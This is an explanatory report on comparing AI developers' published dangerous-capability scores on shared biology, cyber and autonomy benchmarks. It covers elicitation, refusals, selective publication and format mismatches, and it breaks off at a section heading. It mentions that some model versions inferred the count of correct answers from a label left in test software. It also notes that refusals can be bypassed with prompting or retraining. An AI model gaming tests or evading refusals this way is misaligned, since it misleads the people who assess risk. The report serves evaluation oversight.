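# Comparing AI Developers' Dangerous-Capability Scores on Shared Public Tests

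## What the scores are and why anyone compares them

Companies that build large AI models run dangerous-capability tests, which measure abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Most of this testing covers biology relevant to weapons, attacks on computer systems, and autonomous work, especially AI research. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the results in a system card (some companies call it a model card or model report), which describes the model's testing and safeguards. Much of the testing uses private questions, but a handful of tests are public and several developers run the same ones, so readers can compare their scores.

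People compare these scores partly because they distrust what companies report about their own products. Suppose one developer's models score about as well as their rivals in coding and general science but twenty points lower in virology. The models may know less virology, or the developer may have tested them carelessly or in a way that makes them look safer than they are. These explanations are hard for an outsider to tell apart.

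### How a score leads to safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading developers, describes a sequence that begins with an inexpensive comparison between the new model and an older one. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can usually stop there. If it does better, testers look for bottlenecks, which are skills, such as practical laboratory work, that experts believe a novice would need but lack when trying to make a weapon. A model that supplies those skills may go on to a simulation, in which novices work through a harmless stand-in for the whole process, some with the model's help and some without. In practice the steps overlap. Developers use public tests mostly early in the sequence, so a low score on one can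 spare them the expensive later testing as well as the safeguards.

The safeguards depend on thresholds, which are levels of ability that a company has described in advance and at which it must strengthen its protections. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership, which must also consider revenue and release dates, accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to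 pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Crossing a threshold delays a developer's work and adds expense. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The new monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead, according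 to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI could have avoided some of these delays, restrictions and expenses if its tests had put Astra just below the Critical threshold.

But that saving exists mainly near a threshold. A model far below the threshold needs no extra safeguards whatever its exact score, and a developer that has already decided to apply them gains little from a lower score. One public test also doesn't usually determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR notes that the policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Other developers weigh many results together, which is getting harder. Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research had come to require "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." A company that wanted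 a convenient answer could reach it through that subjective judgment without changing any published score.

### What a high score is worth

The abilities that trigger safeguards are also abilities that customers pay for. The announcement that placed Astra at the Critical level also reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed." To its credit, OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the test's material might have been in the model's training data, and built a second test from 20 flaws that had come to light more recently.

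Cyber skill has commercial value because defenders need it as well as attackers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists defensive tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft that depend on the same ability to find weaknesses in software. Dangerous and marketable skills overlap even more in autonomous work. The Frontier Model Forum names SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, as a common measure of autonomous capability, and developers quote the same test when they advertise coding models. There is demand for virology skill too. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, almost all the working virologists surveyed expected large productivity gains from a model that could match them at troubleshooting experiments.

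So a developer can have reasons to want a lower score and reasons to want a higher one, sometimes for the same model at the same time. The incentive to score high is probably strongest in coding and cybersecurity, where the market is large, while the incentive to score low should be strongest for a model close to a threshold that the company would rather not cross. Readers can't tell from a score whether either incentive affected it, and anyone who looks only for understated scores will misread some results.

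### The tests that several developers share

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model troubleshoots virology lab work. Each of its 322 questions describes an experimental scenario, 221 of them with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Practising virologists wrote the questions from their own experience, and SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. Testers can make the questions multiple-choice or open-ended, and they mark open-ended responses against answers that other experts have checked. SecureBio also gave virologists questions from their own specialties to provide a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people that a model's score can be compared with. The test covers standard methods, so a high score shows skill at troubleshooting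 but does not directly measure danger.

LAB-Bench is a broader set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences. In its ProtocolQA part, the model is given a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake and chooses the change that would fix it. Each answer is marked against a key.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is closer to an ordinary exam, with 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) left out the most sensitive material and asked about related or prerequisite knowledge. They take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is less conclusive, because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into the steps that a weapon requires.

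Cybench is the older of the two common hacking tests. Zhang, Perry and colleagues built it from 40 challenges used in "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. In one challenge, a website's code exposes a username and password, and a mistake in the login check lets an intruder skip the second security step. A model passes a challenge only if it produces the flag. Each challenge also has smaller questions that lead through it, so a tester can award partial credit, but a score earned that way means something different from one based only on flags.

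*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects instead of competition puzzles. The model receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input passes if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The test has four levels of difficulty, depending on how much information the model gets, and the second hardest is the standard. Developers have used the test in system cards for the Claude, Kimi and GLM models. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 flaws, and the model must find and repair the flaws as well as trigger them.

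Tests of autonomy give the model longer tasks. METR's RE-Bench sets open-ended machine learning engineering problems and scores the results on a scale based on expert human solutions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is a length of time instead of a percentage. METR records how long people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The original set had 170 tasks, all of which could be scored automatically, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

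A model with a four-hour horizon therefore has even odds of completing a job that takes a person four hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against confusing this with the length of time the model can work unattended. Ratios between horizons can also mislead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

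### What the tester has to choose

The questions are public, but whoever runs them still makes many decisions, and most of the vocabulary of the field is about those decisions.

Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw out a model's best performance, including the wording of the prompt, the tools, how much the model may reason before answering, and sometimes extra training. It can change a score a great deal. When Wang and colleagues switched on extended reasoning for OpenAI's GPT-5, its success rate on CyberGym rose from 7.7% to 22.0%. The same switch made only a slight difference to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so adding a fixed number of points to every score would not correct for it. Developers sometimes fall short on elicitation without any sign of intent. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step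 by step.

In hacking and autonomy tests, much of the elicitation lies in the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, open files, see the results and try again over many steps. A model on its own only produces text. Two developers who test equally good models with different scaffolds are testing different combinations of model and scaffold.

A model refuses when it declines to do what the prompt asks, usually because it was trained to treat such requests as harmful. If a tester counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that knows a great deal of virology but won't discuss it gets the same score as one that knows nothing. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent refusals by telling the model that it was a security expert taking part in a challenge. Developers can address the problem more effectively by testing a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it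 refuse. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing this general kind of model, which it calls "low-refusal", on the grounds that even attackers with modest resources can get past refusals with clever prompting or a little retraining.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets at each task. Pass@1 is the success rate with a single attempt. Pass@k is the success rate with k attempts, where a task counts as solved if any attempt works. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

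### Where a gap can come from

Say developer A publishes 60% on Cybench and developer B publishes 45%. The difference amounts to six challenges.

B's model may really be worse at hacking. Most people interpret a lower score this way, and they are often right. In biology, a real gap can even be deliberate. Li and colleagues built a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, and a developer who successfully used a similar method would publish a low score that accurately reflected what the model could do.

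The gap may instead come from how the developers tested their models. A may have used a better scaffold or allowed more attempts, or B may have tested the version of its model that refuses harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members produce these figures, cautions that developers may run and score the same benchmark differently, which makes results hard to compare without careful standardization.

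A third possibility is that both companies measured well but made different choices about what to publish. A developer that has run a test under five settings can accurately report the highest result, the lowest or all of them, or it can leave the test out. The charts in OpenAI's announcement of Astra showed results for the model with the wider cyber access that the company grants to approved defenders, and OpenAI disclosed this in a note. The ordinary public version would probably have looked less capable.

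Some of the gap may also be luck. If each task counts as an independent draw, a score p on n tasks has a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of √(p(1 − p)/n). For scores near 50%, that is about 8 percentage points on Cybench's 40 tasks, 3 on the VCT's 322 questions and a little over 1 on CyberGym's 1,507 flaws. At that level, two equally able models would score 15 or more points apart on Cybench roughly one time in six. This estimate is crude, and it probably overstates the role of luck because both models face the same 40 tasks. A 15-point gap on CyberGym would be far too large for chance to explain.

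These causes can also hide a difference. If A's model is much stronger but A made little effort to draw out its ability, the two companies may publish the same score, and nobody comparing system cards will have a reason to look further.

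## Listing which tests each developer reports and which it leaves out

Readers can compare only the scores that developers publish, so the comparison starts with a list of the tests each developer reported and the ones it left out. A table works well for this, with one row for each model release and one column for each public test.

Each cell gets one of four codes. "Reported" means the developer published a score on the test in roughly its original form. "Altered" means the developer published a score after changing the questions, the format or the marking. "Dropped" means an earlier system card included the test but the new one doesn't, and the code is followed by the developer's reason or a note that it gave none. "Never reported" means no card from that developer has included the test.

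Establishing that a developer has "never reported" a test requires searching all its earlier cards. Until someone has done that, "absent" is the safer label. A card that nobody has coded yet gets "not checked", because a blank cell would look as if the developer hadn't reported the test.

The entries also need dates. An undated "never reported" next to xAI's name, for example, might now be wrong. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that xAI had published nothing about biology testing by June 2025. But according to *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), xAI released Grok 4.6, the first Grok model with an extensive model card, in August 2026.

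### The tables

The September 2026 rows below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published two days apart. Anthropic's card covers one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer and is available to vetted users. The June 2025 rows come from Ho and Berg. The bottom row lists newer releases, most of them from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers. Each date applies to every cell in its row.

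**Biology**

| Model release | As of | VCT | LAB-Bench | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Sept 2026 | Reported | Altered | Absent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Sept 2026 | Reported | Dropped, no reason in this card | Absent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | June 2025 | Reported | Not checked | Reported |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | June 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Grok models (xAI) | June 2025 | Never reported | Never reported | Never reported |
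| DeepSeek and Alibaba models | June 2025 | Never reported | Never reported | Never reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta), Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), DeepSeek V4-Pro | July–Nov 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Test names are an unreliable guide to which results belong in the same column. OpenAI lists its own run of the VCT as "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology", and Google DeepMind used the test's earlier name, VMQA, so a reader has to recognise the test from its description as 322 virology questions from SecureBio. Different tests can also share a name. Both September cards include a test called "AAV capsid packaging prediction", in which the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble properly, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked on both. These tests need separate columns because OpenAI's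 model received 5,000 labelled examples before it made predictions for 1,100 other sequences, while Anthropic's model had to judge 1,000 sequences without any labelled examples from the same set. The companies also used different scoring measures.

The "altered" code for Astra refers to ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about faulty lab procedures. OpenAI took 108 of its multiple-choice questions and asked for short written answers instead, which makes them harder. Astra's 41% therefore isn't comparable to another model's multiple-choice score.

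Whether to mark a test "reported" or "altered" is sometimes a matter of judgment. Anthropic recently rewrote the software it uses to run the VCT and regards the old and new versions as equivalent. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old version. The new version reversed their order, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider differences this small meaningful, which is reasonable, but they should be noted in the cell.

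Ho and Berg counted LAB-Bench among the tests Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but by September 2026 it was no longer on Anthropic's list of biology risk tests. Anthropic probably dropped it because it was too saturated to be useful, since Ho and Berg already considered it largely saturated in 2025. Anthropic may have given its reason in one of the cards it published in between, and someone should check those before criticising the company.

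**Cyber**

| Model release | As of | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro | SRE-Bench | CyberGym | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Reported | Reported | Altered | Reported | Absent | Dropped as saturated | Absent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sept 2026 | Reported | Reported | Absent | Absent | Dropped as saturated | Absent | Absent |
| The six newer releases listed under biology | July–Nov 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

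Several of these tests are recent. In ExploitGym, the model tries to turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks. In SEC-bench Pro, it looks for flaws in the engines that run JavaScript in web browsers, and in SRE-Bench, it tries to work out how a program functions without seeing the source code. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader sometimes misjudged which flaw a model had triggered, so it added a second AI agent to check and told the test's maintainer about the problem.

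Both companies report results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but the results aren't directly comparable. On ExploitBench, OpenAI combines five attempts at each flaw, while Anthropic's nearest equivalent combines three. On ExploitGym, OpenAI limits how much text the model may produce, while Anthropic limits the time to two or six hours. Both companies show their main ExploitGym results in charts without stating the figures in the text. Astra's 42.4% comes from Android Central's news report *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

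Retiring a test can also make it harder to compare developers. Now that Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, anyone comparing a new Kimi model with Claude on that test will have to use an older Claude model's score.

**Autonomy**

| Model release | As of | MLE-bench | PostTrainBench | SWE-bench | RE-Bench | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Altered | Altered | Absent | Absent | Absent |
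| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sept 2026 | Absent | Absent | Variants only, as a coding test | Absent | Absent |
| The six newer releases listed under biology | July–Nov 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The autonomy table covers the parts of the cards that deal with AI research ability, plus Anthropic's general coding results. The two companies have no public test in common in this table. OpenAI used a revised MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, with 72 problems and new scoring. It also used a shortened PostTrainBench, which gives the model five hours instead of ten to improve a smaller AI model. Anthropic did not run its usual automated research tasks, saying that recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

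Both companies now use private tests built from their own work. OpenAI's contains 41 real bugs from its research experiments, of which Astra solved 78%. In Anthropic's, called CoBench, the model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The two tests measure similar skills and are probably more realistic than the public ones. But neither company is likely to share its internal code and messages with a competitor, so outsiders probably won't be able to compare the two models on either test.

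Free Systems ran into this problem on a larger scale when Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards, along with release pages and evaluation reports, to see whether the useful parts would fit on trading cards. They found that two releases could each come with long tables of results and still share "relatively little clean, head-to-head evidence." Developers ran different tests, and when they ran the same test, they often used different versions, tools or settings.

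### How much of the testing is comparable

In June 2025, Ho and Berg sorted each company's biology tests by type. Benchmarks, which they defined as closed-ended questions that software can mark, made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They consider benchmarks the only kind of test that readers can easily compare numerically across companies.

These percentages are based on very few tests. Benchmarks made up four of the ten tests reported for Claude Opus 4, two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported the same number of benchmarks, but Anthropic's share was lower because it also reported six other tests, including trials of how much a model helps people plan an attack. A high share of benchmarks can simply mean that a company reported few other tests.

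One of OpenAI's two benchmarks was an unpublished set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Ho and Berg concluded that, outside the saturated public tests, it was rare to know how one company's model would do on another company's test. For instance, nobody outside the companies could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial on acquiring bioweapons, although the two companies' models were about equally capable overall.

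Meta stated that it had tested Llama 4 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but described only red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model. Ho and Berg found no published biology testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Those companies may have run tests without publishing them, and xAI wrote in its draft risk policy that it had looked into using four tests.

### How leaving out results distorts the record

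A developer can mislead readers without publishing a single false number. Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models and each runs the same six tests, with these results:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **40%** | 58% |
| 2 | **42%** | 56% |
| 3 | **47%** | **39%** |
| 4 | 55% | **43%** |
| 5 | 57% | **47%** |
| 6 | 59% | 57% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Each developer publishes only its three lowest scores, shown in bold. Both models then appear to average 43%, seven points below their average on all six tests. If a third developer with an equally capable model publishes all six of its results, that model will look more dangerous than the other two. Comparing only shared tests will also mislead readers. Test 3 is the only test that both A and B report, and A's model scores eight points higher on it even though the two models are equal overall.

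The size of the distortion depends on how many results the developer had to choose from. If a model's scores on equally hard tests follow a bell curve around its true level, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the three lowest of six results will average nearly 6 points below that level. The three lowest of twelve will average more than 9 points below it. Publishing only the three highest scores would overstate the level by the same amounts.

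Readers usually don't know how many results a developer has. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 and other Claude models, according to METR's statement in Anthropic's card, and the card itself covers far fewer. This gap is not evidence of selective publication, because most of those benchmarks may have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, and a company that wanted to hide results would hardly send them to an outside evaluator. But it shows how much room a company that shares less has to choose which results to publish. A developer could remove most of the doubt by publishing its list of tests before running them.

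### Innocent reasons for a gap

Developers leave out tests for many reasons unrelated to looking safe. Readers usually can't prove which reason applied, but some cards contain better evidence than others.

Saturation is the most common explanation for retiring a test, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave it for the hacking tests they retired. A claim of saturation needs support, such as the last scores and a harder test used instead. In 2025 Anthropic described the VCT as saturated because a Claude model had passed the expert baseline, but Ho and Berg pointed out that the best score by any model was then only 43.8% and thought Anthropic had probably made a mistake. Anthropic was still reporting the VCT more than a year later.

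It also helps to consider whether the missing score would have made the model look more or less dangerous. Retiring a saturated test removes a high score from the record, so a company might do it to look safe as well as to get a better test. In biology, OpenAI retired two tests on which Astra had done badly. Astra scored 0% on one of them, which asked it to pick out the protein that would bind to a target. OpenAI had found that some versions of the model could guess the number of correct answers from a label left in the test's software. A company that wanted to look safe would have had good reason to keep that test, but OpenAI published the scores one last time, explained the flaw and introduced three replacements.

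Some private tests are better than the public ones. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but on the newer set of flaws that OpenAI built to check that score, it succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. The private test therefore leaves more room for improvement. A developer can justify replacing a public test with a private one if its card says who wrote the new questions, how many there are and what score would cause concern, and reports the old and new tests together at least once. Reporting checklists such as STREAM exist partly to get developers to publish these details.

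New private tests don't always replace old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform its threshold decisions from "additional informational assessments." *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) identifies several new ones. One asks the model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics, and another has it run a simulated laboratory. OpenAI has not yet set a level of concern for the laboratory test. It also kept its older tests for the High biology threshold, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that scores on those fell slightly.

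Hazardous content is a good reason to withhold some findings. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. OpenAI kept the details secret but published the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at this. A developer that withholds findings as hazardous should be able to publish a similar verdict or name a trusted outsider who saw the full results. Hazard is a much weaker reason to withhold a score on a public test, because an attacker learns very little from a percentage. Ho and Berg also doubted that safety explained all the secrecy they found, because companies left out harmless facts too. For instance, Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores in its trial on acquiring bioweapons.

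A developer may also skip a test because results on an easier one have made it unnecessary. OpenAI did not give GPT-6 Luna, its smaller model, the tests for the Critical biology threshold, because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High threshold. OpenAI published Luna's High-threshold scores, so readers can check part of that reasoning. Anthropic published no hacking scores for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model's safeguards pass hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It reported results for Mythos 5.1, the same model without those safeguards, so readers can still judge the underlying ability.

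Finally, a developer may have no access to the test. SecureBio ran several of its own tests on Astra, including a second version of the VCT, and a company that doesn't work with SecureBio may have no scores to report for them. A developer that gives this reason should name whoever controls the test and say whether it asked for access. Lack of access is not a convincing reason for leaving out a test like WMDP, which anyone can download.

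## Checking that two developers ran the same questions in the same format

OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, scored 59% on the virology test in OpenAI's own run. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released nineteen months after o3. The two scores are not directly comparable because OpenAI used an easier answer format. When SecureBio tested o3 in its own stricter format, o3 scored 44%, so comparing 59% with 61% would greatly understate how much OpenAI's models had improved at virology.

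A reader can catch most mismatches in questions or format by checking five facts about each score: which release of the test the developer used, how many questions it had, whether the questions included images, what form the answers took, and whether the developer left out any tasks. It helps to check the release first and the rest in this order, because a different release can explain differences in the other four.

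### Release and number of questions

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, while the published Virology Capabilities Test has 322. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio started with more than 500 questions from 68 virologists and removed some during review, so the set of 350 may date from before the review was finished. The differences were probably too small to change scores much, but outsiders can't confirm that without results for individual questions.

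SecureBio has since revised the test and describes the new version, VCT-v2, as more resistant to shortcuts, which are ways of finding the right answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the correct options might be longer or more carefully worded than the others. If shortcuts had inflated a model's score on the original VCT, its score should be lower on VCT-v2, provided the new version is otherwise about as hard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, roughly three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra each time. SecureBio calculated these scores using only the questions the models answered.

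That is good evidence that shortcuts didn't help GPT-6.2 Astra much. Another developer's model might rely on them more, so the two versions may not be interchangeable for every model. A table should therefore give VCT-v2 its own column.

Developers sometimes misstate their own question counts. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic describes 15 web hacking challenges and 22 cryptography challenges, but the charts below the text show results out of 13 and 18. The numbers in the text match those Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4 six months earlier, so the company probably changed the tests and reused the old description. The count shown with the results is therefore safer to copy.

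When a test has several parts, readers also need to know which ones the developer ran. All three developers whose reports Reed and colleagues discuss used questions from LAB-Bench. Anthropic ran four parts on Claude Opus 4, including one on reading scientific figures. Google DeepMind ran three parts and left out the one on figures. OpenAI ran only one part, ProtocolQA, in a rewritten form. Google DeepMind also ran only the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, so its overall result would not be comparable with one that included the cybersecurity questions.

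### Text-only or with images

About two thirds of the VCT's questions include an image, and the other 101 are text only. A model that gets 60% of the text-only questions and 50% of the image questions right would score 53% on the whole test. A developer that ran only the text questions would publish 60%, making the model look seven points better than an equally able model tested on every question. If a model can't read images and its developer counts every image question as wrong, a score of 60% on the text questions becomes 19% overall.

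The text-only score is also less precise. The standard error for a score near 50% is about 5 percentage points on 101 questions, compared with about 3 on 322, using the formula given earlier for random variation.

In its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio plotted results for the full test and the text-only questions separately, so that readers could compare each with other scores on the same questions. The 52% reported in the body of the assessment was for the full test. When a developer gives a single score without saying whether the image questions were included, the number of questions usually shows which version the developer used.

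### One correct choice or all of them

OpenAI gave o3 the virology questions in a "single select" format, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a multiple-response format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The scores for o3 and its predecessor o1, which Reed and colleagues set side by side, look very different in the two formats:

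| Format | o1 | o3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct choice (OpenAI's run) | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| All correct choices (SecureBio's run) | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

The easier format made both models look more skilled and hid the difference between them. This could matter for safety, because a developer that compares each new model with an older one might stop testing if the two tie. OpenAI did not treat its result as reassuring, and wrote in the same card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out, so OpenAI did not ignore its advice.

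Part of the difference in level comes from guessing. If a question has m options and one correct choice, a blind guess is right with probability 1/m. If any non-empty combination of the options could be the correct answer, that probability is 1/(2^m − 1).

| Options per question | Guessing score, one correct choice | Guessing score, all correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.2% |
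| 6 | 17% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's description of the test doesn't give the number of options, which readers need to pick the right row. With five options, a model that knew 49% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 59%.

Guessing cannot explain the tie, however. With five options per question, guessing shrinks the gap between two models by only a fifth, so a nine-point difference in knowledge would still produce a gap of about seven points in their scores.

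Partial knowledge is a better explanation. A model can pick one correct statement while being quite unsure about the others, and the single-choice format gives it full credit. In the multiple-response format, one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. If a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 81% of the time, independently, it gets all five right 35% of the time (0.81⁵). If its accuracy on each statement rises to 85%, it gets all five right 44% of the time. A four-point improvement on single statements is therefore enough to produce the whole gain SecureBio measured. Real models' errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration. But a four-point improvement would be easy to miss in OpenAI's run, because on 350 questions the difference between two models scoring 59% has a standard error of up to 4 points.

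Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% could be the test's saturation point in the easier format, meaning that better models would not score much higher. It is unlikely to have been a fixed upper limit, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra later selected every correct answer on about 61% of the questions, and a model that can do that can presumably pick one correct answer at least as often. Disputed answers could still contribute to a limit, since SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key.

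The tester and the questions changed along with the format, which weakens the comparison. Format is still the most likely cause of the different score levels, especially since the average human score was 40% in OpenAI's format and about 22% in SecureBio's. To measure its effect on the gain properly, one tester would have to give both models the same questions in both formats.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro used the single-choice format and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 used multiple-response, so comparing their published scores gives Gemini an advantage that came from the format. Subtracting a fixed number of points from Gemini's score can't correct for this, because the single-choice format added 24 points to o1's score and only 15 to o3's.

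### OpenAI's rewrite of ProtocolQA

Changing a test's format can also make it harder, as it did when OpenAI asked for written answers to 108 of ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions. Without a list of possible fixes, the model can't guess from the options or work backwards from them.

OpenAI disclosed nearly everything readers needed to know about the change. It named the original test, said how many questions it had converted and explained that the new version was harder and more realistic. It also had 19 PhD scientists take the rewritten test, so readers did not have to rely on human scores from the old format, and warned that the model might have seen online discussion of the original questions. Reed and colleagues praise this disclosure and contrast it with the one for the virology test in the same card, where OpenAI named the format but did not explain how the choice might affect the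 result.

Readers can still compare OpenAI's models with each other on the rewritten test if the company keeps the questions and marking the same.

### Tasks that developers left out

Each task in a hacking or coding test comes with software that has to run on the developer's computers. Some of this software won't run, so developers report a score on the tasks that worked.

Anthropic has repeatedly left out some of Cybench's 40 challenges. It ran 39 on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from that September, covers 37. Anthropic then ran 39 on Claude Opus 4.5 in November and 35 on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Each time, it blamed its infrastructure, sometimes along with a lack of time, and did not name the missing challenges. Only one challenge was missing in November, so at least four of the five missing in April must have worked then.

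These changes make it hard to compare even a single model's scores. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in its own card. In Anthropic's April chart, it scored 89% on the 35 challenges that Anthropic had kept from Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic explained that its grading software had marked some successful attempts as failures. But the smaller set could also account for the rise. Removing the four dropped challenges would raise 82% to 91% if Opus 4.5 had always failed them, or lower it to 80% if it had always solved them. Since 89% lies between those limits, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the corrected grading.

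OpenAI handled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that people have checked for errors, more consistently. For all its runs in the o3 card, it used "a fixed subset" of 477 tasks that it had validated on its own systems, so the choice of tasks doesn't distort comparisons between its models. Anthropic used a "hard subset" of the same test to assess autonomy in Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Because those tasks were chosen for their difficulty, a low score on them doesn't show that a Claude model is worse than an OpenAI model tested on nearly all 500.

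Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks and reported a score of 83%. The 22% that Wang and colleagues reported for GPT-5 with extended reasoning came from only 300 tasks, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CyberGym Benchmark* (2026), an online guide that warns against comparing the two figures directly. The 300 is worth confirming in the original paper, because the guide is a secondary source and its table lists a 67% score for Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic's card reports for Opus 4.6.

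Two CyberGym scores may measure different things even when the tasks are the same. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic reported how often models triggered the flaw they had been told about and how often they found a different flaw that still crashed the repaired program. Over 30 attempts, newer models did worse on the second measure. Anthropic thinks this is because they were better at finding the flaw described in the instructions. A reader who confused the two measures could therefore mistake an improvement for a decline.

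### How far missing tasks can move a score

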